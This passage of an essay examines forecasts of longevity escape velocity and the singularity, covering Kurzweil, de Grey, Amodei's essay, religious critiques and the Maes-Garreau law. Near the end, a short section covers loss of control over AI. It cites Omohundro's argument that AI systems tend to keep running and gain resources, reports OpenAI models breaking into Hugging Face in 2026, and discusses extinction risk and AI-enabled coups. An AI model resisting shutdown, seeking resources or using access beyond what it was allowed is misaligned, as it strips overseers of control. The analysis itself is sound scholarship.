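Some demographers think Olshansky is too pessimistic. Jdanov and Jasilionis (2024), in *Optimistic versus pessimistic scenarios for future life expectancy*, point to groups within countries that are ahead of the national average. Bonnet, Alliger and colleagues (2026), in *Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity*, looked for such groups in 450 regions of western Europe. Average annual gains in life expectancy fell by roughly half between the 1990s and 2018–2019, to 55 days for men and 35 for women. The decline was much smaller in the top tenth of regions, where men still gained 77 days a year in the 2010s and women 44.

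These regions suggest that life expectancy has not reached a ceiling. But escape velocity would require it to rise by a full year every year, and demographers dispute whether the actual rate is nearer to a quarter of that or a tenth. In a discussion with Olshansky recorded in AFAR's *How Realistic is a 100 year life*, the economist Andrew Scott put current gains at about one year per decade. He compared life expectancy to a telescope whose early sections are already almost fully extended, so any further length must come from the last ones.

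De Grey accepted that the 2024 study had scientific merit but objected to its title. He thought the study provided solid evidence that lifespans will not rise much without breakthroughs against ageing, but no basis for calling such breakthroughs implausible. He is right that past death rates cannot rule out a new kind of treatment, and Olshansky's team agreed that the limits they described "are not brick walls". But this shows only that escape velocity is possible. A breakthrough would have to make death rates fall at least five times as fast as they did in the half-century to 2016, and more would have to follow for as long as people hoped to live.

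No such breakthrough has yet reached patients. *Translating Geroscience Into Clinical Practice*, a review of research on treatments for ageing, concludes that no drug has yet been shown to extend healthy life in humans. Past gains in life expectancy have also included years of poor health. *Aging rate indicators and the search for anti-aging drugs* cites a finding that life expectancy rose by 4.5 years for American men and 2.4 years for American women between 1990 and 2016. About a quarter of the men's gain and a third of the women's was time spent in poor health.

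Kurzweil is much more confident than de Grey. *Machines of Loving Grace* quotes his 2024 forecast that by 2029 "diligent" people will get back a full year for each year that passes, and more than a year after that. It also notes his 2009 claim that technology would be able to return him to a biological age of 40 by 2024, which did not happen.

De Grey's new forecast will be easier to check than most claims about a singularity. Five years at escape velocity would cut the risk of death at every age by about 35 per cent, whereas five years at the average pace of the fifty years to 2016 would cut it by about 8 per cent. But a single successful treatment could also produce a 35 per cent fall, even if no others followed. De Grey says the first generation of treatments would give people only about twenty more years, so nobody could be sure they had reached escape velocity until the second generation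 arrived.

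## Superintelligence as a route to longer life

De Grey thought human researchers could defeat ageing without help from superhuman machines. Other writers expected such machines to do it, and so saw longer life as a consequence of the singularity. Hopes for unlimited progress and much longer lives had already appeared together two centuries earlier.

### From Condorcet to the cover of *Time*

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, wrote a history of human progress while hiding from France's revolutionary government. It was published in 1795, after his death (Baker, 2004, *Sketch for a Historical Picture of the Progress of the Human Mind*). Its last chapter, the *10th Epoch*, describes a feedback loop in which better science improves teaching and better teaching speeds up science. Condorcet also expected that medicine would end infectious disease and that people would eventually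 die only from accidents or a slow decay of their powers. He saw no fixed limit to how late that decay might come.

Condorcet added, "Certainly man will not become immortal," and distinguished two meanings of an "indefinite" increase. The average lifespan might rise forever towards a ceiling it never reaches, as it would if it gained 10 years, then 5, then 2.5, and so on. Or it might eventually pass any given number. Condorcet admitted that nobody knew which was true. Even the second kind of increase is a much weaker condition than longevity escape velocity. If lifespan grew by one year per century, it would eventually pass any number, but everyone alive would still grow old and die. His forecast also relied only on the growth of knowledge and a fairer society, not on a greater-than-human mind.

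In 1993, Vinge included immortality in the best future he could imagine, but he argued that a mind that never grew could not live for ever, because within a few millennia it would only be repeating itself. A mind that kept growing might end up feeling little kinship with the person it had once been. On this view, people who want to live for ever must become superhuman. The argument applies less to the lifespans that medicine could provide, because accidents at anything like today's rates would kill most people before their minds began to repeat themselves.

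Kurzweil made the connection into a plan. In *Fantastic Voyage: Live Long Enough to Live Forever* (2004), he and the physician Terry Grossman described three "bridges", each of which would keep people alive until the next was ready:

- **Existing medicine:** people stay healthy with the knowledge already available. According to Time, Kurzweil was taking up to 200 pills and supplements a day.
- **Biotechnology:** Kurzweil told MIT Technology Review in an early interview that within ten years bioengineering would add at least a year to human lifespans every year.
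- **Nanotechnology and AI:** microscopic robots repair the body from inside, working in the bloodstream and brain like "repaving crews", in the words of an article that Seton Hill University (2005) reproduced.

De Grey's successive treatments are also meant to keep people alive until the next ones arrive, but Kurzweil's last bridge depends on AI. Kurzweil's plan also depends on his claim that the rate of progress doubles every decade, which Scientific American's *Hope Springs Eternal* quotes from the book.

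Kurzweil (2005), in *The Six Epochs*, included death in his definition of the singularity, a period of change so fast and deep that it irreversibly transforms human life, including the ideas that give life meaning, "from our business models to the cycle of human life, including death itself". People would be able to live as long as they wanted, which he distinguished from living for ever. In this definition, death is something the singularity changes, not a test of whether it has happened. A question-and-answer page on the website for *The Singularity Is Near* states more clearly that longer life comes first. It lists "vastly extended longevity" among the benefits of tiny robots and calls these benefits "just the precursor" to the singularity, which comes when machines repeatedly redesign themselves.

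The February 2011 cover of Time, "2045: The Year Man Becomes Immortal", lost this distinction by turning Kurzweil's date for a vast increase in intelligence into a date for the end of death. Reason's *Time Magazine Stumbles Upon The Singularity* noted that the article concentrated on Kurzweil and de Grey, although de Grey had by then spent years explaining how his event differed from Kurzweil's. *In 2045, the End of Aging?* (2011), published by Fight Aging!, itself an advocate of longer life, called it implausible that medicine would have "everything in hand" by 2045, though escape velocity might be possible by then.

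### Repairing the body or copying the mind

According to The Week's summary, *TIME's report on our robotic future*, the *Time* article mentioned two ways to avoid death. Medicine might repair the body, or people might transfer their minds to machines.

Repairing the body requires treatments that undo the damage of ageing at least as fast as it builds up. The brain is probably the hardest organ to repair because, unlike replacing liver cells, replacing brain cells might erase the memories they help to store. If the repair works, though, there is no doubt that the patient has survived.

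Copying the mind, usually called mind uploading, requires more assumptions:

1. A mind depends on the pattern of activity in a brain, and not on the living cells that produce it.
2. Some device can record that pattern in enough detail.
3. Computers can run the recorded pattern.
4. The person whose brain was recorded survives as the copy.

Better technology might establish the second and third assumptions, but no experiment could settle the fourth. The copy would remember the original's life and sincerely claim to be the same person, whether or not it was. If the recording leaves the brain unharmed, the original person goes on ageing while the copy runs elsewhere, and few people in that position would feel they had escaped death.

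Chalmers was less worried about this. He told Scientific American (2010) that people lose consciousness every night, and that each waking is a little like the beginning of a new person. If ordinary survival is no more than that, he reasoned, then being rebuilt as a computer program after death is "good enough" too. The comparison with sleep is weak, however, because a sleeper's brain stays alive and active all night, while a program may have no physical connection to the person who died.

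One advantage of uploading over medicine is that an uploaded mind could survive an accident by keeping backups. It would then face Vinge's tape-loop problem in full, and it would depend on whoever owned the computers it ran on.

### From intelligence to knowledge

The claim that superintelligence will bring longer life is easiest to test as a chain:

1. Someone builds a superintelligence.
2. It works out how ageing happens and what would stop it.
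3. That knowledge leads to therapies that work in people.
4. Trials show that the therapies are safe and effective.
5. Most people can get them.

Popular accounts often skip most of these steps. Computerwoche's *QuickStudy* summarizes Kurzweil as claiming that superhuman intelligences "will know which genes to turn on and off" to prolong life indefinitely. Even with that knowledge, people would need a safe way to switch those genes in trillions of living cells.

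Dario Amodei of Anthropic made a much more careful case in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, which has the same title as the critical chapter on Kurzweil. His "powerful AI" is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and runs as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He guessed that it could compress the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five to ten years by designing and directing experiments as well as analysing data.

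Amodei also listed limits that greater intelligence cannot easily overcome: the speed of the physical world, missing data, complexity, human rules and institutions, and the laws of physics. Cells take time to grow, and many experiments cannot start until earlier ones have produced results. A laboratory mouse lives for two to three years, so a decade allows only three or four full lifespan experiments in a row, even if many run in parallel. Amodei was therefore very sceptical that AI could deliver a century of progress in one year. AI's breakthroughs in mathematics in 2026 are a poor guide to how fast it could advance medicine, because mathematics does not require growing cells or following patients.

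His evidence for a tenfold speed-up is that a few discoveries drive most progress in biology, and that people could often have made them sooner. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realize that it could edit genes, which suggests that ingenuity was scarce. But missed opportunities are obvious only in hindsight, and the example leaves out the promising leads that came to nothing.

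Other readers thought Amodei too cautious. A commenter in *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, saw no reason why AI would stay only slightly better than the best humans for a decade. Amodei had already addressed this in a footnote, saying that AI would probably improve itself but that slow experiments would limit the benefit. If he is right, a true superintelligence might not cure ageing much sooner than the powerful AI he describes.

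This route to longer life also depends on the superintelligence working on ageing. It would contribute nothing if it pursued some other goal or if people did not trust it with biology.

### AI-designed drugs and ageing trials in late 2026

AI already helps to design drugs, but none of these drugs has been shown to slow ageing. The most advanced drug designed with generative AI is rentosertib, which is being tested for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that progressively scars the lungs. On 9 September 2026 its developer, Insilico Medicine (2026), announced the first dose in what it called the world's first phase III trial of such a drug. Phase III trials are the large comparisons on which regulators usually base approval.

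The evidence so far comes from smaller studies. Rentosertib's phase 2a trial in China, whose main results were published in 2025, had 71 patients and lasted twelve weeks. The 18 patients who took 60 milligrams once a day could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more air at the end than at the start, while the average for the 17 on a placebo fell by 20 millilitres. Recursion, another company that uses AI to find drugs, tested a drug for malformed blood vessels in the brain on 62 patients, but dropped it in 2025 when longer follow-up did not confirm the early signs of benefit. In July, Bilodeau (2026) still treated the success of AI-assisted development as an open question in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*

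Rentosertib also produced the result closest to a link between AI and ageing. O'Sullivan (2026), in *AI-designed lung disease drug lowers biological age markers in early trial*, describes a 7 September study that applied six "ageing clocks" to data from a phase 2a trial. These clocks are statistical models that estimate a person's age from proteins. The estimated ages fell, which TechSpot reported under the headline *An AI-developed drug appeared to make patients biologically younger* (2026).

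A simpler explanation is that lung disease can itself change the proteins that the clocks measure, so a drug that treats the disease could lower the estimates without slowing ageing anywhere else. Nobody has shown that people whose estimates fall in this way live longer. Amodei guessed that the most important missing tool was a measure of ageing that stays reliable when researchers target it. A clock would not meet that standard if a drug could lower its estimates without lengthening life.

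Trials against ageing itself have made less progress, and the best-known ones use old drugs developed without AI. TAME, a proposed trial of the diabetes drug metformin, would follow about 3,000 people aged 65 to 79 for six years and count new age-related diseases and deaths. Its organizers were still short of money in 2025, about a decade after they began planning it. The PEARL trial gave participants either a placebo or low doses of rapamycin, a transplant drug that lengthens the lives of mice. It followed 114 people for 48 weeks and found no significant difference between the groups in its main measure, the amount of fat around the internal organs.

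### How long proof would take

A treatment that slows or repairs ageing should lower the risk of death within a few years. This partly answers the usual objection to fast progress, that a trial of longer life must last a lifetime. The number of people a trial needs depends on the size of the effect. The table gives the rough number for a five-year trial with an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect. It assumes, as before, a yearly risk of death of 1 in 1,000 at age 35 that doubles every eight years.

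| Cut in the risk of death | Same as being younger by | People needed, aged 67 | People needed, aged 35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.6 years | 7,300 | 112,000 |
| 50% | 8 years | 900 | 14,000 |
| 75% | 16 years | 270 | 4,200 |

A treatment that lowered the risk for 67-year-olds to that of 59-year-olds would therefore need a smaller trial than TAME. This supports Amodei's argument that trials are slow mostly because most drugs barely work. His example is the Covid vaccines, which regulators approved within a year. But a vaccine trial can finish quickly because many people catch the virus within months. Healthy adults in their thirties almost never die, so proving that a treatment extends their lives would take the longest, although they have the most years to gain.

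A five-year trial cannot show that a benefit lasts beyond those five years. If people treated at 67 still had a 67-year-old's death rate at 72, ageing would seem to have stopped, but damage that the treatment missed might still kill them at 95. Amodei concedes in another footnote that medicine might double the human lifespan within his five to ten years without anyone knowing it yet.

In an October 2025 lecture, Kurzweil instead predicted that simulated "digital trials" would replace human ones, according to MIT News' *Ray Kurzweil ’70 reinforces his optimism in tech progress*. Simulations could rule out many bad drugs early, but to replace human trials they would have to predict what a new treatment does to a human body over decades. Researchers could check those predictions only by following people for decades.

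### Access

Amodei is optimistic about access because new medicines generally reach patients once they exist, unlike some other technologies that work well. Americans were less hopeful in a 2013 Pew Research Center survey about treatments that would let people live to 120 or beyond. Smithsonian Magazine reports that two-thirds expected only the wealthy ever to have them, and 56 per cent said they would not use them. Because the treatments don't exist, these answers are weak evidence of what people would do.

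How much a breakthrough would raise average life expectancy depends on how many people have access to it. If 1 per cent of a population gained 70 years each and everyone else gained nothing, the average would rise by about eight months. Kurzweil avoids this difficulty by saying that the gains will start with the people most diligent about their health. That makes his forecast harder to test, because such people already live longer than average.

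### The forecasts of Amodei and Kurzweil

Amodei forecasts in his essay that the human lifespan could double to about 150. He reasons that life expectancy nearly doubled in the twentieth century, from about 40 to about 75, so a compressed twenty-first century might double it again. He was more conditional at the World Economic Forum in January 2025, where, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Sees AI-Powered Advances Doubling Human Lifespans*, he said a doubling is "not at all crazy" if one believes it would otherwise take 100 years.

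That condition is doubtful. The record for national life expectancy has risen by about two and a half years per decade, so another century at that pace would take it from 87 to about 112. Most of the twentieth century's gain came from preventing early deaths, as Amodei acknowledges, and few of those are left to prevent. The table assumes that the risk of death doubles every eight years, which means half of all 35-year-olds die by about 83. For half of them to reach 150, the risk would have to double only every 27 years. Amodei also points to drugs that lengthen the maximum lifespan of rats by 25 to 50 per cent, but the same percentage gain would extend a person's life from 80 years to between 100 and 120.

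Escape velocity requires less progress than a doubled lifespan. Death rates would have to fall about five times as fast as they did in the half-century to 2016, and Amodei expects biology to advance about ten times as fast. If death rates fell in proportion to the pace of research, people would reach escape velocity long before anyone could expect to live to 150. That assumption is weak, because death rates at the oldest ages have responded least to past progress. Amodei places the doubled lifespan first and adds that there is no guarantee that escape velocity is biologically possible.

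Kurzweil's date for escape velocity has moved several times. The ten years he gave in an early interview passed long ago. Nautilus' *Ray Kurzweil Still Lives in Utopia* (2024) gives the date in his latest book as 2030, and in his October 2025 lecture he said "roughly 2032". Gefen (2026), in *‘By 2032, we will defeat aging’*, repeats 2032 and describes scientists as "far from convinced". A Ukrainian news report, 24 Канал's *Футуролог каже* (2026), gives 2029. In the same report, Kurzweil claims that research already gives back about four months of life for every year lived. The long-run average is about three months, and recent gains have been smaller.

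Even if the threshold is reached in 2032, as Kurzweil predicts, that alone would not keep old people alive indefinitely. Jefferson Public Radio's *Could AI extend your life indefinitely?* (2025) gave his age as 77, so he would be about 84 in 2032. If the risk of death stopped rising at that age but did not fall, a person would live about 14 more years on average. Kurzweil is counting on later progress, which he expects to give back more than a year of life each year and make people healthier.

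### Either, both or neither

Kurzweil still dates the singularity to 2045, thirteen years after he expects longevity escape velocity. On his timetable, medicine reaches escape velocity before the singularity, but it needs much better AI than exists now. In the table, the two events are separate, and "singularity" means the emergence of superintelligence.

| | People reach escape velocity | People do not reach escape velocity |
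|---|---|---|
| **Superintelligence arrives** | Machines find treatments for ageing, trials confirm them and people can get them | Machines pursue other goals, kill everyone, or find that some damage is beyond repair |
| **Superintelligence does not arrive** | Human researchers, perhaps with specialized AI, keep improving repair treatments, as de Grey proposed | AI levels off, and lifespans rise slowly, as Condorcet expected, or stop rising |

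Each of these outcomes is logically possible, so neither event implies the other. A superintelligence could still make escape velocity much more likely, if each link in the chain held. It could also make it impossible by causing human extinction, which falls in the top right-hand box. Mind uploading does not fit neatly into any of the boxes, because people might survive in the sense that mattered to them even though medicine had done nothing about ageing and official statistics recorded them as dead.

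## Is the singularity a wish to escape death?

Kurzweil's timetable would bring both superintelligence and an end to ageing within the lifetimes of most people now alive. Many critics think this is why people believe it. They see the singularity as a religious hope in technical dress, in which a great event is coming soon and those who live to see it need never die. The charge combines three claims:

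1. Ideas about the singularity resemble religious ones.
2. People believe in the singularity because they fear death.
3. The forecast is therefore false.

Most of the critics' evidence concerns the first claim, and some of it concerns the second.

### The rapture of the nerds

Many evangelical Christians, especially in the United States, believe that in the Rapture Christ will take living believers to heaven without their dying. According to the SF Encyclopedia, a character in Ken MacLeod's 1998 novel *The Cassini Division* calls the singularity "the Rapture for nerds". A Los Angeles Review of Books review of *The Rapture of the Nerds*, a novel by Charles Stross and Cory Doctorow that borrowed the phrase for its title, describes MacLeod's use as dismissive and ironic.

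First Things' *The “Rapture” and the “Singularity” Have Much in Common* turns the joke into an argument by listing parallels. Both events are supposed to happen at a specific moment, both rest on faith, and both offer hope that death will be defeated. The first two parallels are loose. Few meanings of "singularity" involve a specific moment, and the article uses a biblical definition of faith, confidence in things hoped for and not yet seen, that would fit any forecast of a welcome event.

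The science-fiction writer David Brin made a stronger historical case in the 1998 discussion of Vinge's ideas. He placed the singularity in a tradition of "techno-transcendentalism", the hope of reaching a higher state through knowledge and skill instead of prayer or moral discipline. His earlier examples included Marxism, Freudian psychology, eugenics, the nuclear power of the 1950s and space colonies. He observed that such hopes often came with contempt for existing society. Yet Brin thought a singularity very likely, because "the alternative is simply too awful to accept". Weapons of mass destruction were spreading so quickly that he thought only a rapid growth in wisdom could prevent disaster. This is closer to wishful thinking than anything in Good's argument, because how awful a disaster would be has no bearing on whether a singularity will prevent it.

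In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), the religion scholar Robert Geraci compared the popular books of Moravec and Kurzweil with ancient Jewish and Christian writings about the end of the world. He argued that in both, people feel trapped in a flawed world, expect a perfect one to replace it, and hope to enter it in purified bodies. For Moravec and Kurzweil, the new body is a machine or a computer program. Geraci also contrasted these Western hopes with Japanese attitudes to robots, which he linked to a different religious background. This contrast suggests that religion influences what people expect from technology, but Japan and the West also differ in many other ways.

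Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher, make a different criticism. They argue that the values behind much of the effort to build AGI descend from Anglo-American eugenics. Their 2024 paper, which DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* introduces, is mainly about eugenics and the promise of utopia. "TESCREAL" is an acronym for seven overlapping movements, including transhumanism, belief in the singularity and effective altruism. The paper traces people and ideas that these movements share. For example, the biologist Julian Huxley, who popularized the word "transhumanism", was also a president of the British Eugenics Society. Gebru and Torres also have an objection to AGI that doesn't depend on this history. Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, summarizes it as the claim that nobody can make a system safe if its uses are undefined.

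Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, asks whether the label is informative. It is a poor guide to what people expect from superintelligent machines, because it covers both Kurzweil, who thinks they will respect humanity, and Yudkowsky, who thinks they will probably destroy it.

### Kurzweil's father

The best evidence that fear of death motivates a believer comes from Kurzweil himself. The science journalist Adam Becker describes it in *More Everything Forever* (2025). Kurzweil's father, a conductor, died of a heart attack in 1970 at 57, when Kurzweil was 22. Kurzweil says this loss first led him to explore what technology might make possible. He has kept 50 boxes of his father's belongings and expects AI to recreate his father from these, from DNA found at the grave and from the memories of people who knew him. He has already made a chatbot from his father's writings.

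Becker concludes that the singularity's most important attraction for believers is the end of death. In the interview *Adam Becker Takes Aim at Silicon Valley Nonsense* (Hendrix, 2025), he says technology leaders have "almost a religious faith" that lets them stop worrying about death once the right AI arrives. He says the belief also gives them a sense of purpose, excuses them from moral and legal limits, and persuades them that what makes them rich is good for humanity. If all these motives are at work, fear of death is only part of the explanation.

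Kurzweil's case is also weak evidence about other people's motives. In *The Singularity Cult* (2025), the journalist John Horgan, who debated Kurzweil at the 2008 Singularity Summit, calls believers a "cult" and suggests that technology billionaires want more life as well as more money and power. That is plausible, but he offers no evidence of what they privately fear. In a review of Kurzweil's latest book, Sarosiek (2025) makes a more limited criticism, which readers can check against the text without guessing at anyone's motives. She finds that the book's language of inevitability turns technological progress into a "secular eschatology", a non-religious doctrine of how history ends.

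### What a motive can and cannot show

The singularity could happen even if everyone who believes in it fears death. Many people want a cure for cancer because they are afraid of dying from it, but their fear is not evidence of whether researchers will find one. The arguments of Good and Chalmers also contain no premise about anyone's lifespan. Refuting them requires showing that machines cannot design better machines, or that the improvements will run out.

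A wish reduces the value of a forecaster's opinion. Suppose other evidence gives superintelligence a 20 per cent chance of arriving by 2045. An impartial expert has an 80 per cent chance of predicting it if it is coming, and a 20 per cent chance if it isn't. If this expert predicts it, the chance that it is coming rises to 50 per cent. But a wishful expert who is 80 per cent likely to predict it in either case adds no information, so the chance stays at 20 per cent. Discovering the wish is therefore a reason to ignore the prediction, but it doesn't make superintelligence less likely.

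The resemblance to religion could also count against the forecast, because if people have often predicted an imminent transformation and have always been wrong, the next such prediction is probably wrong too. A commenter on *AI timeline predictions*, a forum post, suggested the Second Coming as a comparison for this reason. Another replied that comparing AI with the Second Coming, instead of with predictions about space travel or energy, assumes the answer. Both comparisons have some merit, but direct evidence about what AI can do is more informative.

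Apart from his account of motives, Becker offers direct evidence against Kurzweil's predictions. In 2005 Kurzweil wrote that the resolution of non-invasive brain scanners was doubling about every year. At that rate it would have improved about 500,000-fold by 2024, but Becker reports that it was not appreciably better than in 2000. Kurzweil also expected tiny machines in the 2020s that could manufacture almost any product. These failures count heavily against his plans for uploading minds and repairing bodies from inside. They matter much less for an intelligence explosion, which needs neither technology.

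The critics' own forecasts need the same checking. Their understanding of why people hope for the singularity did not help them predict how fast AI would advance. Becker's chapter quotes the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who warned in 2024 that another "AI winter", a period of stalled progress, might come soon. Since then, AI systems have become able to complete much longer tasks and have solved famous problems in mathematics.

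Suspecting a forecaster's motives is most useful when the evidence leaves the forecaster room to choose. Kurzweil's date of 2045, for example, depends heavily on the threshold he chose. His own later figures for progress in computing would move it to the early 2070s, when he would be over 120. This is a good reason to check his assumptions closely, though it does not show that he chose the date to suit himself.

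### The Maes-Garreau law

If forecasters want the singularity to save them, they should tend to date it just before they expect to die. Pattie Maes, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, looked for this pattern among people who had publicly predicted that minds would be copied into computers. In a 1993 talk called "Why Immortality Is a Dead Idea", she compared their dates with the years they would turn 70. According to Brooks, her colleague at the time, the dates matched in every case. But Maes did not publish the talk or keep the data.

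The journalist Joel Garreau noticed a similar tendency in predictions about other technologies. In 2007 Kevin Kelly, an editor at *Wired* magazine, named it after Maes and Garreau in *The Maes-Garreau Point*, published on The Technium. His law is that most favourable predictions about future technology fall within the forecaster's lifetime. He collected the predictions of a singularity that he could find and reported that half of them did, assuming that everyone lived to 100. That is short of the majority his law requires, even with a lifespan that few people reach.

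Kelly's version is also much weaker than what Maes reported. A 30-year-old who expects a singularity in twenty years fits it, whatever the reason for the forecast. Kelly's own explanation does not involve fear of death. He wrote that people find it hard to picture the world after they are gone, so they imagine events they might live to see.

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, tested the stricter version, in which the predicted date falls at the end of the forecaster's life. They used a collection of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, taking the midpoint when a forecaster gave a range. For the 55 predictions where he and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's year of death, they compared it with the predicted year.

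Only 12 of the 55 predictions, or 22 per cent, fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. An earlier analysis, in *AI timeline predictions*, had found 6 of 37, or 16 per cent. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that the evidence did not support the law. They did not say how many matches to expect by chance. As a rough comparison, if predictions were spread evenly over the thirty years before and after each forecaster's expected death, about one in six, or 9 of the 55, would fall within five years of it. The 12 observed therefore show little sign of clustering.

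The predictions fitted a different pattern better. Of 62 predictions by experts, 21 put human-level AI between 16 and 25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 by non-experts. One explanation is that a forecaster who names such a date can claim to be working on something important but will probably have retired before anyone can prove the date wrong. That would also be a bias, but one unrelated to a wish to escape death.

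The two explanations predict different effects of age. If people expected AI just before their own deaths at about 80, a 30-year-old would put it fifty years away and a 70-year-old ten. If everyone said "twenty years", age would make no difference. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* later checked this with a newer version of the same data and found a correlation of −0.017 between forecasters' ages and how far away they thought AI was. The correlation would have been close to −1 if everyone had expected AI near the end of their own life, and zero if age made no difference.

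These results have limits:

- Both tests used essentially the same collection of predictions, which the Singularity Institute had paid for. The institute had an interest in the subject, though it made the data public.
- Turning a vague phrase such as "within thirty years" into a single date required judgement.
- A few forecasters who were strongly influenced by fear of death could be hidden among many who were not.
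- The predictions were about human-level AI, which would not by itself save anyone's life.

The last of these is the most serious. AI Impacts points out that the law might still hold for predictions about mind uploading or the singularity, which are the kind Maes and Kelly collected. Nobody appears to have repeated the test on these predictions with data that others can check.

Another finding in Armstrong and Sotala's paper, that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts, was wrong. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced it to a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. The error affected the comparison between the two groups, not the test of the Maes-Garreau law.

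Kurzweil's predictions only partly fit the law. He was 51 when he first gave 2029 as the date for human-level AI, and an American man of that age could then expect to live until about 2026, which counts as a match by Armstrong and Sotala's standard. But in 2045, his date for the singularity, he would be 97, well beyond his life expectancy. He also has less need than most people to live that long, because he expects later machines to be able to recreate him from his frozen body and his belongings. He has kept the same date for AI since 1999 but has repeatedly pushed back his date for longevity escape velocity, so if a wish has distorted any of his forecasts, it is more likely the one about ageing.

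### Believers who expect to be killed

Many people who expect superintelligence fear that it will kill them. A wish to escape death does not explain why Yudkowsky, the best-known example, would believe that everyone may soon die. People can also wish to escape death without expecting a singularity. De Grey has spent his career trying to defeat ageing, but he does not think this requires superhuman machines. Carrico argues that rising average life expectancy guarantees nothing for any particular person, and a singularity would not guarantee anyone's survival either.

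Critics answer that religions have always had visions of doom as well as salvation. In another interview, Riley's *More Everything Forever, MORE MORE MORE!*, Becker argues that people take comfort in thinking they have "the inside track on the truth", even when the truth is that the world is about to end. He thinks Yudkowsky is sincere and gets a clear sense of mission from the danger. Ali (2019) similarly places discussion of existential risk, the danger that humanity will be destroyed, in a tradition of Western religious ideas about the apocalypse, though his main concern is race.

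Roko's Basilisk, a thought experiment posted on an internet forum in 2010, supposes that a future superintelligence might punish people who knew it could exist but did not help create it. *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?* examines the anxiety this caused on the forum and the idea's debt to older religious arguments. The title refers to the philosopher Blaise Pascal, who argued that believing in God is the safer bet because the possible reward is infinite. Roko's Basilisk is a newer version of this argument in which a machine threatens punishment.

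This answer supports the first of the three claims, that the ideas resemble religious ones, but weakens the second. If people believe in the singularity because it gives their lives meaning, fear of death is no longer the main explanation. And if hope of immortality and fear of extinction both count as evidence of a religious motive, it is hard to say what would count as evidence against one. The critics can fairly reply that someone who fears extinction may also hope for immortality. Vinge's 1993 paper raised both possibilities.

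AI Impacts suggested checking whether people who expect AI to be good for society also expect it sooner. If the wish to be saved were shaping forecasts, optimists should give earlier dates than pessimists of the same age. If people mainly wanted to live at a decisive moment in history, both groups should favour early dates. However, early dates from both groups would not prove a bias, because both might be responding to the same progress in AI.

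## Different consequences, and the errors that come from mixing them

In Vinge's 1993 paper, extinction and immortality are both possible results of one event, the arrival of superhuman minds. If medicine lengthened life without such minds, people would face different problems, including pensions, inheritance and access to treatment. The table compares the arrival of superintelligence with radical life extension by medicine alone.

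| | Superintelligence | Radical life extension |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts | A few AI companies and governments, and later perhaps the machines | Researchers, drug companies, regulators and everyone who accepts treatment |
| How fast | Days to decades | Decades, because people grow older only one year at a time |
| What people can reverse | Perhaps nothing, once they have lost control | Most of it, since patients can stop treatment and parliaments can change pension rules |
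| Who is at risk | Everyone, including people who never use AI | Mainly people without access, and young people shut out by the old |
| Who must respond | AI companies, security agencies and governments acting together | Health services, pension funds, tax authorities and legislatures |

### What superintelligence could do

People lose control of a machine when they can no longer correct it or switch it off. This can happen even if the machine isn't hostile, because a system with almost any goal is more likely to achieve it if it keeps running and gains more money, energy and computing power. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro set out this argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). The argument assumes that the machine has stable goals and plans well ahead, which may not be true of every advanced system. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 showed only a limited version of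 the problem, because OpenAI could still shut them down.

Extinction is the extreme case, and the only estimates of its probability are opinions. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). Depending on how the question was worded, between 38 and 51 per cent put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 10 per cent or more.

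A superintelligence that stayed under control could still be dangerous, depending on who controlled it. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that people who seize power have always needed others to cooperate. Soldiers can refuse to fire, and officials can refuse to carry out orders. If machines could do their work and obeyed only a few people, this check would disappear, and a later uprising would have little chance of restoring it.

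Paid work could end even if control stayed widely shared, because employers will not pay a person much more than the cost of a machine that does the job equally well. The researchers in Grace's survey gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but when asked about automating every occupation, they put the date at 2116. The two questions describe nearly the same thing, so neither date is reliable. Governments that rely on wage taxes would need other revenue, and most people would need other income. Laws could provide both, so the end of paid work is much easier to repair than extinction or a permanent dictatorship.

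### A population that stops ageing

The best-known projection of a population without ageing is *Demographic Consequences of Defeating Aging* (2010), by the demographers Leonid Gavrilov and Natalia Gavrilova. They chose Sweden for its unusually detailed population records and projected a hundred years ahead from its 9 million people in 2005. In one scenario, everyone's risk of death stops rising at 60. Half of men would then live past 134 and half of women past 180, yet the population would grow by only 22 per cent. *Overcoming Population Arguments to Living Longer*, by Max More, an advocate of life extension, also gives results for other assumptions.

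| Assumption | Change in Sweden's population, 2005–2105 |
|---|---|
| No treatment | Falls by a third |
| 10% of people stop ageing | Falls by 28% |
| 10% at first, then 1% more each year, with the last 5% refusing | Falls by 13.5% |
| Everyone's risk of death stops rising at 60 | Rises by 22% |
| Everyone's risk falls from age 40 to that of a ten-year-old | Rises by 47% |

The figure of 22 per cent understates the effect of treatment because it compares 2105 with 2005. Sweden would have about 6 million people in 2105 without treatment and about 11 million with it, or roughly 80 per cent more. The projection is more useful as a comparison than as a forecast, since Sweden's population has grown to more than 10 million, largely through immigration.

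*An Interview With Leonid Gavrilov And Natalia Gavrilova* (2018) explains that even if nobody died, population would have an upper limit if women had fewer than two children each on average. With an average of 1.6, each generation would be four-fifths the size of the last. A generation of 1 million people would have 800,000 children, then 640,000 grandchildren, and so on, and the total would never exceed 5 million. At 1.9 children the limit is 20 million. At exactly two, each generation adds another million without end, and above two the growth is exponential. The limit is therefore reassuring only if fertility stays well below two, which might not happen if treatment also lengthened women's fertile years.

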